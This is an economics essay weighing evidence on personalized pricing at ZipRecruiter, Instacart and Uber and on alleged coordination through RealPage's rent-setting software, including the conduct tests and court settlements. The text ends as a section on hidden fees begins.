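ZipRecruiter is free for job seekers and charges employers by the month. In 2015 its standard price for small employers was $99. That September, Dubé and Misra worked with the company to test other prices (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2022). Each of 7,867 new employers saw one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random.

About 24% of employers subscribed at $99, 18% at $199 and 11% at $399. Revenue per visitor was therefore highest at $399, about $44 compared with $24 at the old price of $99. Employers who paid more tended to cancel sooner, but over four months this hardly changed which prices earned the most.

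Before seeing a price, each employer had to describe itself and the job, including the state, the type of work and any benefits such as health insurance. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 yes-or-no variables and used them to estimate the chance that an employer would subscribe at price p:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(b × p − a))

Here a measures how much an employer with those answers wants the service, and b measures how strongly that employer reacts to price. The software dropped answers that did little to predict sales. Dubé and Misra repeated the estimate 100 times with different weights on the data, so that the prices would reflect their uncertainty about demand. They then chose the price for each employer with the highest expected revenue, p × chance, because one more subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing.

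Suppose a is 0 for two employers, while b, their sensitivity to price, is 0.01 for the first and 0.005 for the second. The best prices are about $128 for the first and $256 for the second, and at those prices each employer has a 22% chance of subscribing. The employer that is half as sensitive to price is charged twice as much for the same service.

The estimates implied these averages per visitor:

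| Pricing | Monthly price | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39 | $95 |
| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | $47 | $71 |
| Personal prices with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42 | $93 |

ZipRecruiter's managers insisted on the price cap because they did not trust predictions far above the prices they had tested, and they worried that very high prices would damage goodwill.

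The company then tried the capped prices on new employers. Revenue per visitor was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at a single price of $249, and $41.59 with personal prices. The model had predicted all three figures fairly well. Personal prices earned about 10% more per visitor than the single $249 price, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two were equally profitable.

### Less than which price?

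With uncapped personal prices, 63% of employers would pay less than $327, and the median price would be $277. But some others would face prices above $1,000, and employers as a group would lose a quarter of their surplus. For each visitor, employers would lose $24 and ZipRecruiter would gain less than $8. With the managers' cautious cap, employers would lose only about $2 and ZipRecruiter would gain about $3.

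The model predicted that about 12% of employers would subscribe whether prices were personal or uniform, or 13% if personal prices were capped. The usual argument for personal prices is that they let more people buy, but here the higher prices would drive away about as many employers as the lower prices would bring in.

People who care about equality might still prefer the personal prices. If new prices changed two employers' surpluses from $10 and $190 to $60 and $90, the average would fall from $100 to $75. But the geometric mean, which gives more weight to whoever has least, would rise from about $44 to $73. By the geometric mean, uncapped personal prices left employers about 1% better off than the best single price, and by a measure that favors equality more strongly, 39% better off. The employers who paid less were more often small companies hiring part-time staff, and those who paid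 more tended to offer good benefits.

All of these comparisons use a baseline of $327, which ZipRecruiter never charged. The old price was $99, and no employer in the second test paid less than that. Soon after the first test, the company raised its standard price to $249 and kept it there until at least May 2021. Compared with $249, the capped personal prices reduced employers' total surplus by 11%. Dubé and Misra argue that the company was already rethinking its prices and would have found a more profitable single price anyway. That makes $327 a reasonable baseline for measuring the effect of personalization alone. But an employer used to paying $99 would have lost far more from the price experiment than from the use of its data.

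Defenders of personalized pricing often don't say which price they are comparing against. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, writes that more than 60% of individual consumers pay less under personalization, mainly those with tighter budgets or less urgent needs. But the customers in the experiment were businesses, and nobody measured how urgently they needed staff. Mary Sullivan probably cites the same field experiment. If so, her 60% figure counts customers who paid less than the calculated best single price, rather than less than the old price.

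Dubé and Misra also used the experiment to calculate prices for 62 combinations of the data that ZipRecruiter could have used. Employers' total surplus was lower under every combination than with the best single price, although in theory some ways of grouping buyers would benefit both sides. The least harmful combination left employers with 87% of their surplus under the single price. But more data did not always hurt them. They did almost $1 per visitor worse if ZipRecruiter could set prices only by the benefits they offered than if it could also use their type of company and number of openings. A law that simply limited how much data sellers could use could therefore hurt the buyers it was meant to protect.

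### Identical baskets on Instacart

In September 2025 the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union tested whether Instacart showed everyone the same prices. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), volunteers joined a video call, put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store in their carts at the same time, and sent in screenshots. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent usable records. The tests covered three Safeway stores and two Target stores.

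About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The price of a whole basket differed by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34 for some people and $123.93 for others.

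These gaps do not show how much anyone overpaid, because nobody knows what the single price would have been without the tests. At the Seattle store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and only 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. The tests might have given a few people a discount from the normal price. At a Target in Ohio, the highest price for a box of pasta was 20% above the lowest, but only 3% above the price most people saw.

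Sometimes only the apparent discount varied. Every shopper at one store could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price next to it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. A retailer could use such a test to learn how the crossed-out price affects sales without changing what anyone pays.

Instacart said it assigned customers to the tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. The results fit that account. Shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Fourteen people who shopped from one conference room got results much like people scattered around the country, so location does not explain the price differences. The researchers also compared prices by age, race, gender and income, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. With so few shoppers at each store, they could have missed a weak relationship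 between these traits and prices. The study is good evidence that Instacart experimented on its customers, but it does not show that the company personalized their prices.

Instacart also said that retailers set their own prices on its platform, but Target told the researchers that Target had no business relationship with it. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

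The tests may matter more for their effect on later prices. Instacart told retailers that its software could raise their sales by 1–3% and their margins on additional sales by 2–5%. Its chief executive said in 2024 that the algorithms helped work out which product categories customers were more price sensitive about. A store that knew this could raise prices on the other products for everyone, and shoppers who compared screenshots would find no difference.

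### How $1,200 a year was calculated

Groundwork Collaborative's best-known figure is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. It starts from Instacart's estimate that each person's groceries cost $363 a month:

$363 × 4 people × 12 months × 7% ≈ $1,220

The 7% appears to be the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. In the study's totals for the five stores, that gap runs from about 4% to 8%. So $1,200 is roughly how much more a household would pay if it always got the highest prices instead of the lowest. Compared with an average shopper, it would lose less.

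The calculation also assumes that the household buys all its groceries through Instacart, from stores that run tests all year. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to tests by product category and location, so a family could pay more than its neighbors for cereal and less for eggs. In one test, a shopper with the cheapest basket had the highest price for peanut butter. Over a year, many of these differences would cancel out. The figure is best read as an upper limit on what the tests themselves could cost a family.

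### How the tests ended

The groups published their findings on December 9, 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters had reported that the FTC was investigating, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In a survey described by James (2026) in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, 72% of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason.

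On December 22, Instacart announced that it was ending all tests of item prices. It promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time will see the same prices. It said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and repeated that they had never used personal data.

Retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on Instacart, so shoppers may still pay different amounts for the same item. Food brands that advertise there may also use data on customers' behavior to choose discounts, as Instacart told the researchers before they published.

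### Uber's fares and drivers' pay

Uber used to set its UK fares by distance and time, and kept a fixed share of 20%, later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing in London. This system sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers cannot see the fare in the app, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers what they paid.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got around this by using data protection law, which gives people a right to the data companies hold about them. With Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that supports gig workers, they collected 258 drivers' records, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

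In the year before the change, drivers earned an average of £22.20 an hour after inflation, counting the time they spent waiting for jobs. In the year after, they earned £19.06, or 14% less. Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of this. Hourly pay for time spent on jobs alone, the measure Uber prefers, fell by 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the decline came from longer unpaid waits. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many new drivers. Extra drivers cost Uber little and shorten passengers' waits, but they leave each driver with fewer trips.

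Uber's average share per trip stayed at 25%, while the median rose to 29%. On some trips it kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, which can raise its income even if the average share does not change. If it keeps 25% of a £10 fare and 25% of a £40 fare, it keeps £12.50 in total. If it keeps 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £40 fare, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £17.

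Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept from each hour of a driver's work, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the worst of the pandemic, so it may not reflect normal conditions. The records for the year immediately before the change do not include what passengers paid.

Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a while. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in drivers' pay per trip in 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips did worse in 2023 than guessing the average. But a model trained on 2023 trips worked well in 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it.

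Uber told the BBC that it did not recognize the study's figures. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that Uber added that its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025. That total is compatible with lower hourly pay, because it also depends on the number of drivers and the hours they worked. The Guardian reports that Uber also denied taking a larger share of higher-value trips. Uber could settle that point by publishing the fare and the driver's pay for a large random sample of trips.

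The study has serious limits as evidence about the algorithm. Its drivers volunteered from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with complaints may have been more likely to sign up. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers could all have changed in the same year, and no comparison group kept the old system. Still, 93 of the 114 drivers with records throughout the two years around the change earned less per hour afterward, so the lower average does not come from just a few drivers.

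### Why a platform can take from both sides

A fixed commission ties the driver's pay to the passenger's fare. Suppose a passenger would pay up to £24 for a trip, and a driver would accept as little as £14. With a £20 fare and a 25% commission, the driver gets £15 and Uber gets £5. If Uber raises the fare, three-quarters of the increase goes to the driver. If Uber instead sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, it can charge £24, pay £14 and keep £10. The passenger is then £4 worse off and the driver £1 worse off, and neither knows what the other was offered.

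But setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately can also make trips possible. Suppose another passenger would pay at most £12, and the driver wants at least £10. With a 25% commission, even a £12 fare gives the driver only £9, so the trip doesn't happen. If Uber charges the passenger £11.50 and pays the driver £10.50, all three gain. On the trips where Uber lost money, it may have paid extra to find a driver.

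How Uber uses this freedom probably depends on how easily passengers and drivers can go elsewhere. A passenger with a rival's app can compare fares in seconds. A driver can turn down a low offer, but if many others are waiting nearby, one of them will probably take it. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behavior. That could mean offering drivers the trips they like best, or learning which drivers will accept lower pay.

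### Whether poorer or needier people pay more

Neither the ZipRecruiter experiment nor the Uber study measured buyers' incomes, and the Instacart study found no clear link between income and price. No field study published in 2026 appears to have tested whether firms charge people more because they are poor or in urgent need. In 2015, the news organization ProPublica reported that residents of Asian-majority ZIP codes paid more for test preparation, according to the Consumer Federation of America. This finding shows that price differences can follow ethnic lines, but not whether those customers had less money or fewer alternatives.

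Firms run experiments large enough to test whether customers do better with personalized offers or a uniform one. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) describes one with 20 million customers in May and June 2024. Half received discounts chosen by a new algorithm. The rest received discounts of 10% to 20% from an older program, which grouped people mainly by how long they had been customers and how much they spent. Because both halves received targeted discounts, the experiment compares two ways of targeting but cannot show whether customers would have done better if everyone had received the same offer.

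Regulators are working mostly from hypothetical cases. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the FTC's proposed policy describes a delivery company that charges people more if they cannot easily leave home, and a ride-hailing company that charges people more if they have no rival apps on their phone.

The FTC's October orders to nine companies could produce better evidence than its earlier study of firms that supply pricing tools, because these companies charge the prices themselves. James reports that they have 45 days to respond and that some must also explain how they set workers' pay. To learn who pays more, the FTC would also need to match those prices to customers' incomes or circumstances.

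### What outsiders can infer from prices

An outsider can use Thereze and Vaidya's method, illustrated earlier with tickets, to judge from prices and sales whether customers gained when a monopolist split them into groups. The outsider can also use the same figures to detect when the method's assumptions, constant demand and revenue-maximizing prices, are wrong.

Suppose a firm sold 100 tickets at $10, and now sells 90 at $8 and 40 at $12. At least 130 people are willing to pay $8, so a single price of $8 would have brought in $1,040, more than the original $1,000. Either demand has grown or $10 was never the best price, so the method does not apply. It also does not apply if the firm earns less in total than before, since the firm could have kept charging everyone $10.

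Other figures can pass these checks without settling whether buyers gain overall. Suppose the firm now sells 70 tickets at $8 and 45 at $12. The result depends on how many of the 100 original buyers are in the $12 group. There must be at least 45, because anyone who pays $12 would also have paid $10, and at most 54, because with 55 the firm would earn more by charging that group $10. If there are 45, they lose $90 while the other 55 save $110, so buyers as a whole gain at least $20. If there are 54, the savings come to at least $92 but the losses could reach about $98, so buyers as a whole could end up about $6 worse off.

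None of the three companies fits the method well. ZipRecruiter's old price was far from the most profitable one. The Instacart study recorded prices but no sales, and Uber has rivals and costs that vary from trip to trip. But even without sales data, we can conclude that buyers have not gained if every new price is at least as high as the old one. ZipRecruiter's personal prices met that condition, so employers were worse off than at the old price of $99.

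### Which view the findings favor

The ZipRecruiter experiment deserves the most weight because it assigned prices at random and then checked its predictions on new customers. It supports the matching view's claim that personal prices can be lower for most buyers, especially smaller ones. But it counts against the broader claim that buyers as a group will gain, at least where one seller faces little pressure from rivals. ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from competitors, so the experiment cannot test the argument that rivals with similar data would bid prices down.

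The Uber study fits the exploitation view better, since drivers earned less while Uber kept more of what passengers paid. But it is weaker evidence, because a surplus of drivers could explain much of the fall in hourly pay. The Instacart study gives little support to either view of personalized prices, since the price differences were apparently random.

Personalized pricing that brings benefits in one market might still do harm overall. Matsushima's *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm* presents a model in which it lets more people buy in one market but does enough damage in another to reduce the total gain. In that case, a study of one firm's customers would show the benefit but miss the damage.

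## Rent-setting software: better information or coordination

ZipRecruiter, Instacart and Uber set prices for their own customers, but landlords who compete for the same tenants often use the same rent-setting software. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier in the US. Tenants and the Justice Department accused it of helping landlords keep rents above the competitive level, while its defenders say the software mainly helps landlords follow the market.

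Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that landlords use RealPage's software to price about 4.2 million apartments. That is a tenth of all US rentals, but about 30% of those in buildings with 20 or more units. In some places nearly every large building has such software, including Irvine, California, where 72 of the 78 buildings in their data had adopted it by 2019.

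### How the software arrived at a rent

RealPage sold three products, called YieldStar, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and Lease Rent Options (LRO). According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), YieldStar and AIRM drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The records came from the programs that landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. LRO relied on figures that each landlord typed in, which were sometimes confidential.

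AIRM uses one model to predict whether a prospective tenant will apply and two to predict whether a current tenant will renew. It uses these forecasts to estimate supply and demand at the building, then recommends a rent for each floor plan. RealPage says a building's own supply and demand matter much more than its competitors' rents. But it also says the software uses pooled, anonymized rents to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price and, from that, how far a rent should move.

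Some built-in rules pushed rents upward, according to the department. The software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each rent, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. It also raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy.

Landlords could refuse the software's recommendations. RealPage's *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022) gives the example of Hurricane Harvey in 2017, when many landlords chose to cap their rents as displaced families looked for apartments in Houston. In ordinary times, managers reportedly accepted 80–90% of the recommendations.

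### Why a landlord might leave apartments empty

Landlords traditionally tried to keep their buildings full, a practice called "heads in beds". *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) describes allegations that landlords using rent-setting software instead kept rents high even as vacancies rose. Two courts found that this would have been irrational without collusion.

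That inference is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a landlord has 1,060 apartments, and an occupied one costs her $1,000 a month more than an empty one, counting upkeep and the lost chance to rent it later for more. If she alone raises rent by 2%, she loses 6% of her tenants. If rent rises by 2% in every large building in the city, she loses only 2.6%, because her tenants have fewer cheap alternatives. These responses are close to the averages Calder-Wang and Kim estimate.

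| Rent | Who changes it | Tenants | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,470 | This landlord alone | 1,060 | $498,200 |
| $1,500 | Nobody | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| $1,530 | This landlord alone | 940 | $498,200 |
| $1,530 | Every large building | 974 | $516,220 |

Acting alone, the landlord earns the most at $1,500, with 60 apartments empty. She would earn slightly less with a full building. So vacancies alone don't prove coordination, and a landlord who stops trying to fill every apartment may have noticed that her rents were too low. Only the increase to $1,530 depends on what other landlords do.

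A landlord may also leave an apartment empty while waiting for a better offer. Over 13 months, renting it immediately for $1,500 a month brings in $19,500, while waiting a month and then renting it for $1,650 a month brings in $19,800.

### What each explanation predicts

If the software only provided better information, landlords without it would be slow to notice the start of a recession, so they would keep their rents too high and lose tenants to software users who had cut theirs. In a boom, landlords without the software would charge too little and fill up, while software users would charge more and have more vacancies.

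If the software sets rents to maximize its users' combined profit, users will charge at least as much as other landlords and have more empty apartments, whatever the state of the economy.

Calder-Wang and Kim also work out what should happen as more landlords adopt the software. If users set rents independently, wider adoption in a recession leaves them fewer landlords who are slow to cut rents to take tenants from, so users' rents and occupancy both fall. In a boom, users compete with fewer underpriced buildings, so both rise. If users coordinate, wider adoption leaves tenants with fewer places to go, so rents rise and occupancy falls.

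| | Better information, recession | Better information, boom | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents compared with others' | Lower | Higher | Same or higher |
| Users' occupancy compared with others' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Users' rents as adoption spreads | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Users' occupancy as adoption spreads | Fall | Rise | Fall |

Both explanations can be true at once. Lower rents among users in a recession would be evidence of better information, but they would not rule out some coordination.

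### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim had yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, covering more than 37,000 buildings by 2019. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which software. They then compared buildings that adopted it with similar buildings in the same metropolitan area that never did.

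In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, landlords who used the software charged almost 4% less than other landlords. By 2015 they charged 2.7% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software made landlords respond faster to market conditions. The rise in occupancy that year is much less certain, because it was about 0.4 percentage points, small enough to be chance, and had disappeared by 2010.

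Tenants do not necessarily gain from this faster response. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software charged markups about 49% above their most profitable level in 2009–2011, but 29% below it in 2016–2019. Better information therefore lowered users' rents in the earlier period and raised them in the later one, when demand for apartments was stronger. Some vacancies help people who need to move, but a tenant whose rent had been below the landlord's most profitable level would still lose.

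The differences between neighborhoods look more like coordination. Where YieldStar's share of apartments was 10 percentage points higher, its users charged about 0.4% more and had occupancy about 0.4 points lower. LRO users showed the same pattern where LRO's share was higher, with somewhat larger effects. Strong local demand can't easily explain this, because it should have filled apartments as well as raised rents. Rising costs could explain it if they hit the neighborhoods where the software was spreading.

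### Testing for coordination

To deal with the problem of costs, Calder-Wang and Kim used what economists call a conduct test, on data from ten cities between 2009 and 2019:

1. Estimate how many tenants each building would lose if it raised its rent, and how many of them would move to each of the other buildings.
2. Calculate the markup that would maximize each owner's own profit, and the markup that would maximize the joint profit of all owners using the same software.
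3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent, which gives the cost that the landlord must have had if that theory were correct.
4. Check whether those costs are related to something that should affect markups but not costs, such as how similar the nearby buildings are in age, quality and number of bedrooms.
5. Favor the theory whose implied costs are less related to it.

Suppose two identical buildings each cost $1,000 a month per tenant to run. One rents for $1,530 and has close rivals that use the same software. The other rents for $1,500 and has rivals that use no such software. If each owner maximizes only its own profit, both markups should be $500, so the first building's costs would have to be $30 higher for no apparent reason. If the software maximizes joint profit, the markups should be $530 and $500, which fits better because both buildings then cost $1,000. The real test makes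 this comparison for thousands of buildings at once.

For the years before RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, the test favored the explanation that YieldStar users set rents to maximize their joint profit over the explanation that each maximized its own. The same was true among LRO users, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. This is roughly what one would expect if the software caused the coordination, since landlords who generally followed other landlords' rents would not follow only those using the same program.

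The large number of landlords also makes ordinary collusion less likely. On a standard concentration index that runs from near 0 to 10,000, Seattle scored 61 for building ownership but almost 2,800 for pricing software. US regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

But the test does not show how far users coordinated. It favors slight concern for other users' profits about as strongly as full joint profit maximization when each is compared with no concern. It also depends on the demand estimates and on the assumption that nearby buildings' features don't affect a landlord's costs. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to RealPage's code, and they stress that their results are not evidence of an illegal agreement.

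### Why the estimates range from $25 to $70

In their paper dated February 18, 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim say that joint pricing added $25 a month to the average user's markup in 2019. In slides for a conference at the FTC six days later, they gave the figure as $53.

Both numbers come from the same table in the paper. The $25 comes from treating YieldStar users and LRO users as two separate groups, even though RealPage owned both products by then. The $53 comes from assuming that RealPage had merged them and was maximizing the combined profit of all its customers. A larger group can charge more because fewer of the tenants who leave one of its buildings go to a landlord outside the group.

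The $25 estimate is the better one for 2019. RealPage has stated that LRO and YieldStar had no access to each other's databases, and Calder-Wang and Kim found that the acquisition had no effect on rents. They also could not distinguish full coordination from competition in their test for the merged company. The $53 estimate is best read as what could happen if RealPage moved all its customers to one system.

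At an average rent of about $1,800, the two figures are increases of 1.4% and 3%. For 4.2 million apartments, $25 a month comes to about $1.25 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim report $1.5 billion, which does not match their monthly total of $105 million. They consider $25 a likely lower bound because other landlords would probably raise their rents too. But the estimate also assumes full coordination within each group, which the test does not establish, so the true figure could be lower.

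The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated the cost at $70 a month for each apartment priced by algorithm. The Council assumed that landlords were coordinating and calculated how far markups would fall if they stopped, so the estimate is not separate evidence of coordination.

Simple comparisons give much larger numbers. UC Berkeley School of Information's *Is Algorithmic Pricing Raising Your Rent?*, a student project, found that buildings using RealPage charged 23 cents more per square foot, or about $200 a month for a 900-square-foot apartment. Much of that gap probably reflects differences between the buildings themselves. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, buildings that used pricing software were on average 15 years newer than those that didn't, and more often had a pool.

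An extra $25 a month is unlikely to make many tenants move. It is close to the $30 increases in the earlier example of the household and the eight firms.

### Full buildings and shared information

Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that the increase is small, compared with the typical cartel overcharge of more than 10%, because apartment buildings have a fixed number of units and most are nearly full. Average US occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026.

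Suppose one landlord raises his rent and five tenants leave. If a rival has plenty of empty apartments, all five might move there, and the two landlords would gain a lot by agreeing not to compete for tenants. If the rival has a single vacancy, it can take only one of the five, so an agreement would be worth much less.

*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) models a rental market in which tenants arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and then leave. It compares landlords who know only their own occupancy, landlords who know everyone's, and landlords who maximize joint profit. In the model, sharing occupancy data intensifies competition because each landlord can cut rents exactly when a rival has apartments to fill. Competition between the two gyms also intensified once they knew where each customer lived. Better forecasts also lower rents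 by giving landlords less reason to keep an apartment empty in the hope of a better offer.

These are good reasons to expect smaller overcharges than in an ordinary cartel. They do not show that the overcharge was zero, and 1.4% of a very large rent bill is still more than a billion dollars a year. The model also does not fit the neighborhood evidence very well. If shared data mainly made landlords compete harder, occupancy should have risen where more of them used the same software, but it fell. Froeb and Tschantz have also consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, which is relevant but does not make their argument wrong.

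Sharing information can have the opposite effect if landlords are already coordinating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an algorithm that knows how strong demand is and chooses how much to reveal. Colluding firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is very strong, so the algorithm does best to report the exact level of demand when it is weak, but only that demand is strong when it is above a certain level. Prices then stay fixed while demand is above that level, and at some levels of demand they are higher than a monopolist would charge.

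Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to distinguish better information from coordination. For each rent, they ask what costs would make it a sensible choice for a landlord who cares only about her own profit, whatever she might know about demand. If those costs are all implausible, better information cannot explain the rent, and landlords must have had some other reason not to undercut each other, such as fear of retaliation. The method matters because the conduct test assumes a particular kind of competition, and a change in what landlords know could look like a change in how they compete. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its abstract does not include a conclusion about RealPage.

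### High prices without shared data

RealPage's users might have ended up with high rents even if the company had never pooled anyone's records. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which each seller's program learned by trial and error which prices were most profitable. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. When one program undercut the other, its rival also cut its price for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

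The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred that stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Where two competing stations both adopted it, margins rose by roughly 28%, according to Doane and colleagues. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their prices. That points to weaker competition as the cause, since better forecasts should have helped a local monopolist too. Petrol stations can serve a rival's customers right away, so they have more to gain from coordination than landlords with full buildings.

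Learning does not always lead to high prices, and in some of the markets Light and Wang studied, it leads to prices below the competitive level. Doane and colleagues cite two studies that suggest learned collusion requires unusually similar programs and can break down when firms differ modestly in patience, data or software, including when the sellers are AI agents.

Landlords who buy the same rent-setting software have unusually similar algorithms. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves, in a model of competing firms, that buyers do worse as the firms' algorithms become more correlated. Suppose two landlords' algorithms each have an 80% chance of predicting that a tenant will pay a high rent. If the predictions are independent, both landlords quote the high rent 64% of the time, and otherwise the tenant can take a lower offer. If the predictions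 always match, both quote the high rent 80% of the time.

A statistical mistake could also raise prices, as when the shoe shop underestimated its customers' sensitivity to price because its rivals raised their prices at the same time. Calder-Wang and Kim list such errors among the possible explanations for their results, along with code written to maximize joint profit. The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that a software company should prefer to recommend competitive prices, since landlords would otherwise be slower to buy the product. But landlords have a good reason to keep using a product that earns them more as others join.

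### What the settlements changed

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025 and settled with RealPage that November. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the main terms:

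- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' confidential data. One exception lets a new building borrow data from a building in another metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Its three existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
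- Landlords must be able to let rents go as far below the floor as above the ceiling.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations, or discuss pricing strategies at their user meetings.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. The government can also reopen the case within five years if the terms have not solved the problem.

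Doane and colleagues object that these terms remove the local, up-to-date data that would let landlords compete for tenants when rivals have vacancies. If their model is right, the settlement could raise rents. Someone who thinks the software did coordinate rents could object that the terms do too little, because if many landlords' programs raise rents in the same month, each could make the shoe shop's mistake without using confidential data. The rules on floors and ceilings seem the easiest to defend, because forecasting demand doesn't require making increases easier than cuts.

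The landlords have been settling separately. A judge approved Greystar's settlement with the Justice Department in March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). The department proposed settlements with Willow Bridge in a July filing and with Pinnacle in September.

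Tenants brought their own class action in Tennessee. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has approved settlements worth almost $360 million. They cover people who rented in buildings licensed for RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. The money comes to about $86 for each of 4.2 million apartments, or less than four months of the $25 markup. The court did not decide whether the landlords had broken the law. It had earlier chosen to weigh the software's harms against its benefits instead of treating the alleged conduct as automatically illegal, partly because landlords had joined at different times and could reject the recommendations.

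Some cases continue. A judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents whom the class settlements cover, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District's trial against RealPage and several landlords was set for March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

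### What a ban would have to show

The federal settlement leaves states and cities free to impose stricter rules. New York has banned algorithmic pricing in rental housing, and RealPage is challenging the law on constitutional grounds, according to Doane and colleagues.

Rents after a ban could help settle the argument. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about coordination, rents in buildings that had used the software should fall slightly and occupancy should rise. If Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol are right, rents should stay the same or go up. The economy matters too, because a ban that also took away better forecasts could keep rents too high in a recession and hold them down in a boom.

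The effect of a ban would be hard to detect. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, before the lawsuits began, and a 1.4% increase is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in rent. Landlords who never used the software might also lower their rents once their competitors did, so comparing the two groups within one city would understate the effect. A convincing study would need to follow many buildings in places with and without a ban, and record both vacancies and the rents of occupied apartments.

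## Hidden fees, loyalty penalties and hard cancellation

Tenants see the rent before signing a lease, but many other charges appear later. A ticket website may add its service fee on the last page of the order, and an insurance policy may renew at a higher price unless the customer acts to stop it.

Such charges can rise further than ordinary prices because fewer people respond to them. Suppose a ticket seller loses 2% of its buyers for each $1 added to the advertised price, but only 1% for each $1 added to a checkout fee. Profit-maximizing software raises a charge until the next dollar would cost as much in lost sales as it brings in. If those rates held, it would stop at a markup of about $50 if it could change only the advertised price, and about $100 if it could change only the fee.

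### Why a rival may not expose a hidden fee

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why an honest competitor can fail to win business by advertising the full cost, even when advertising is free.

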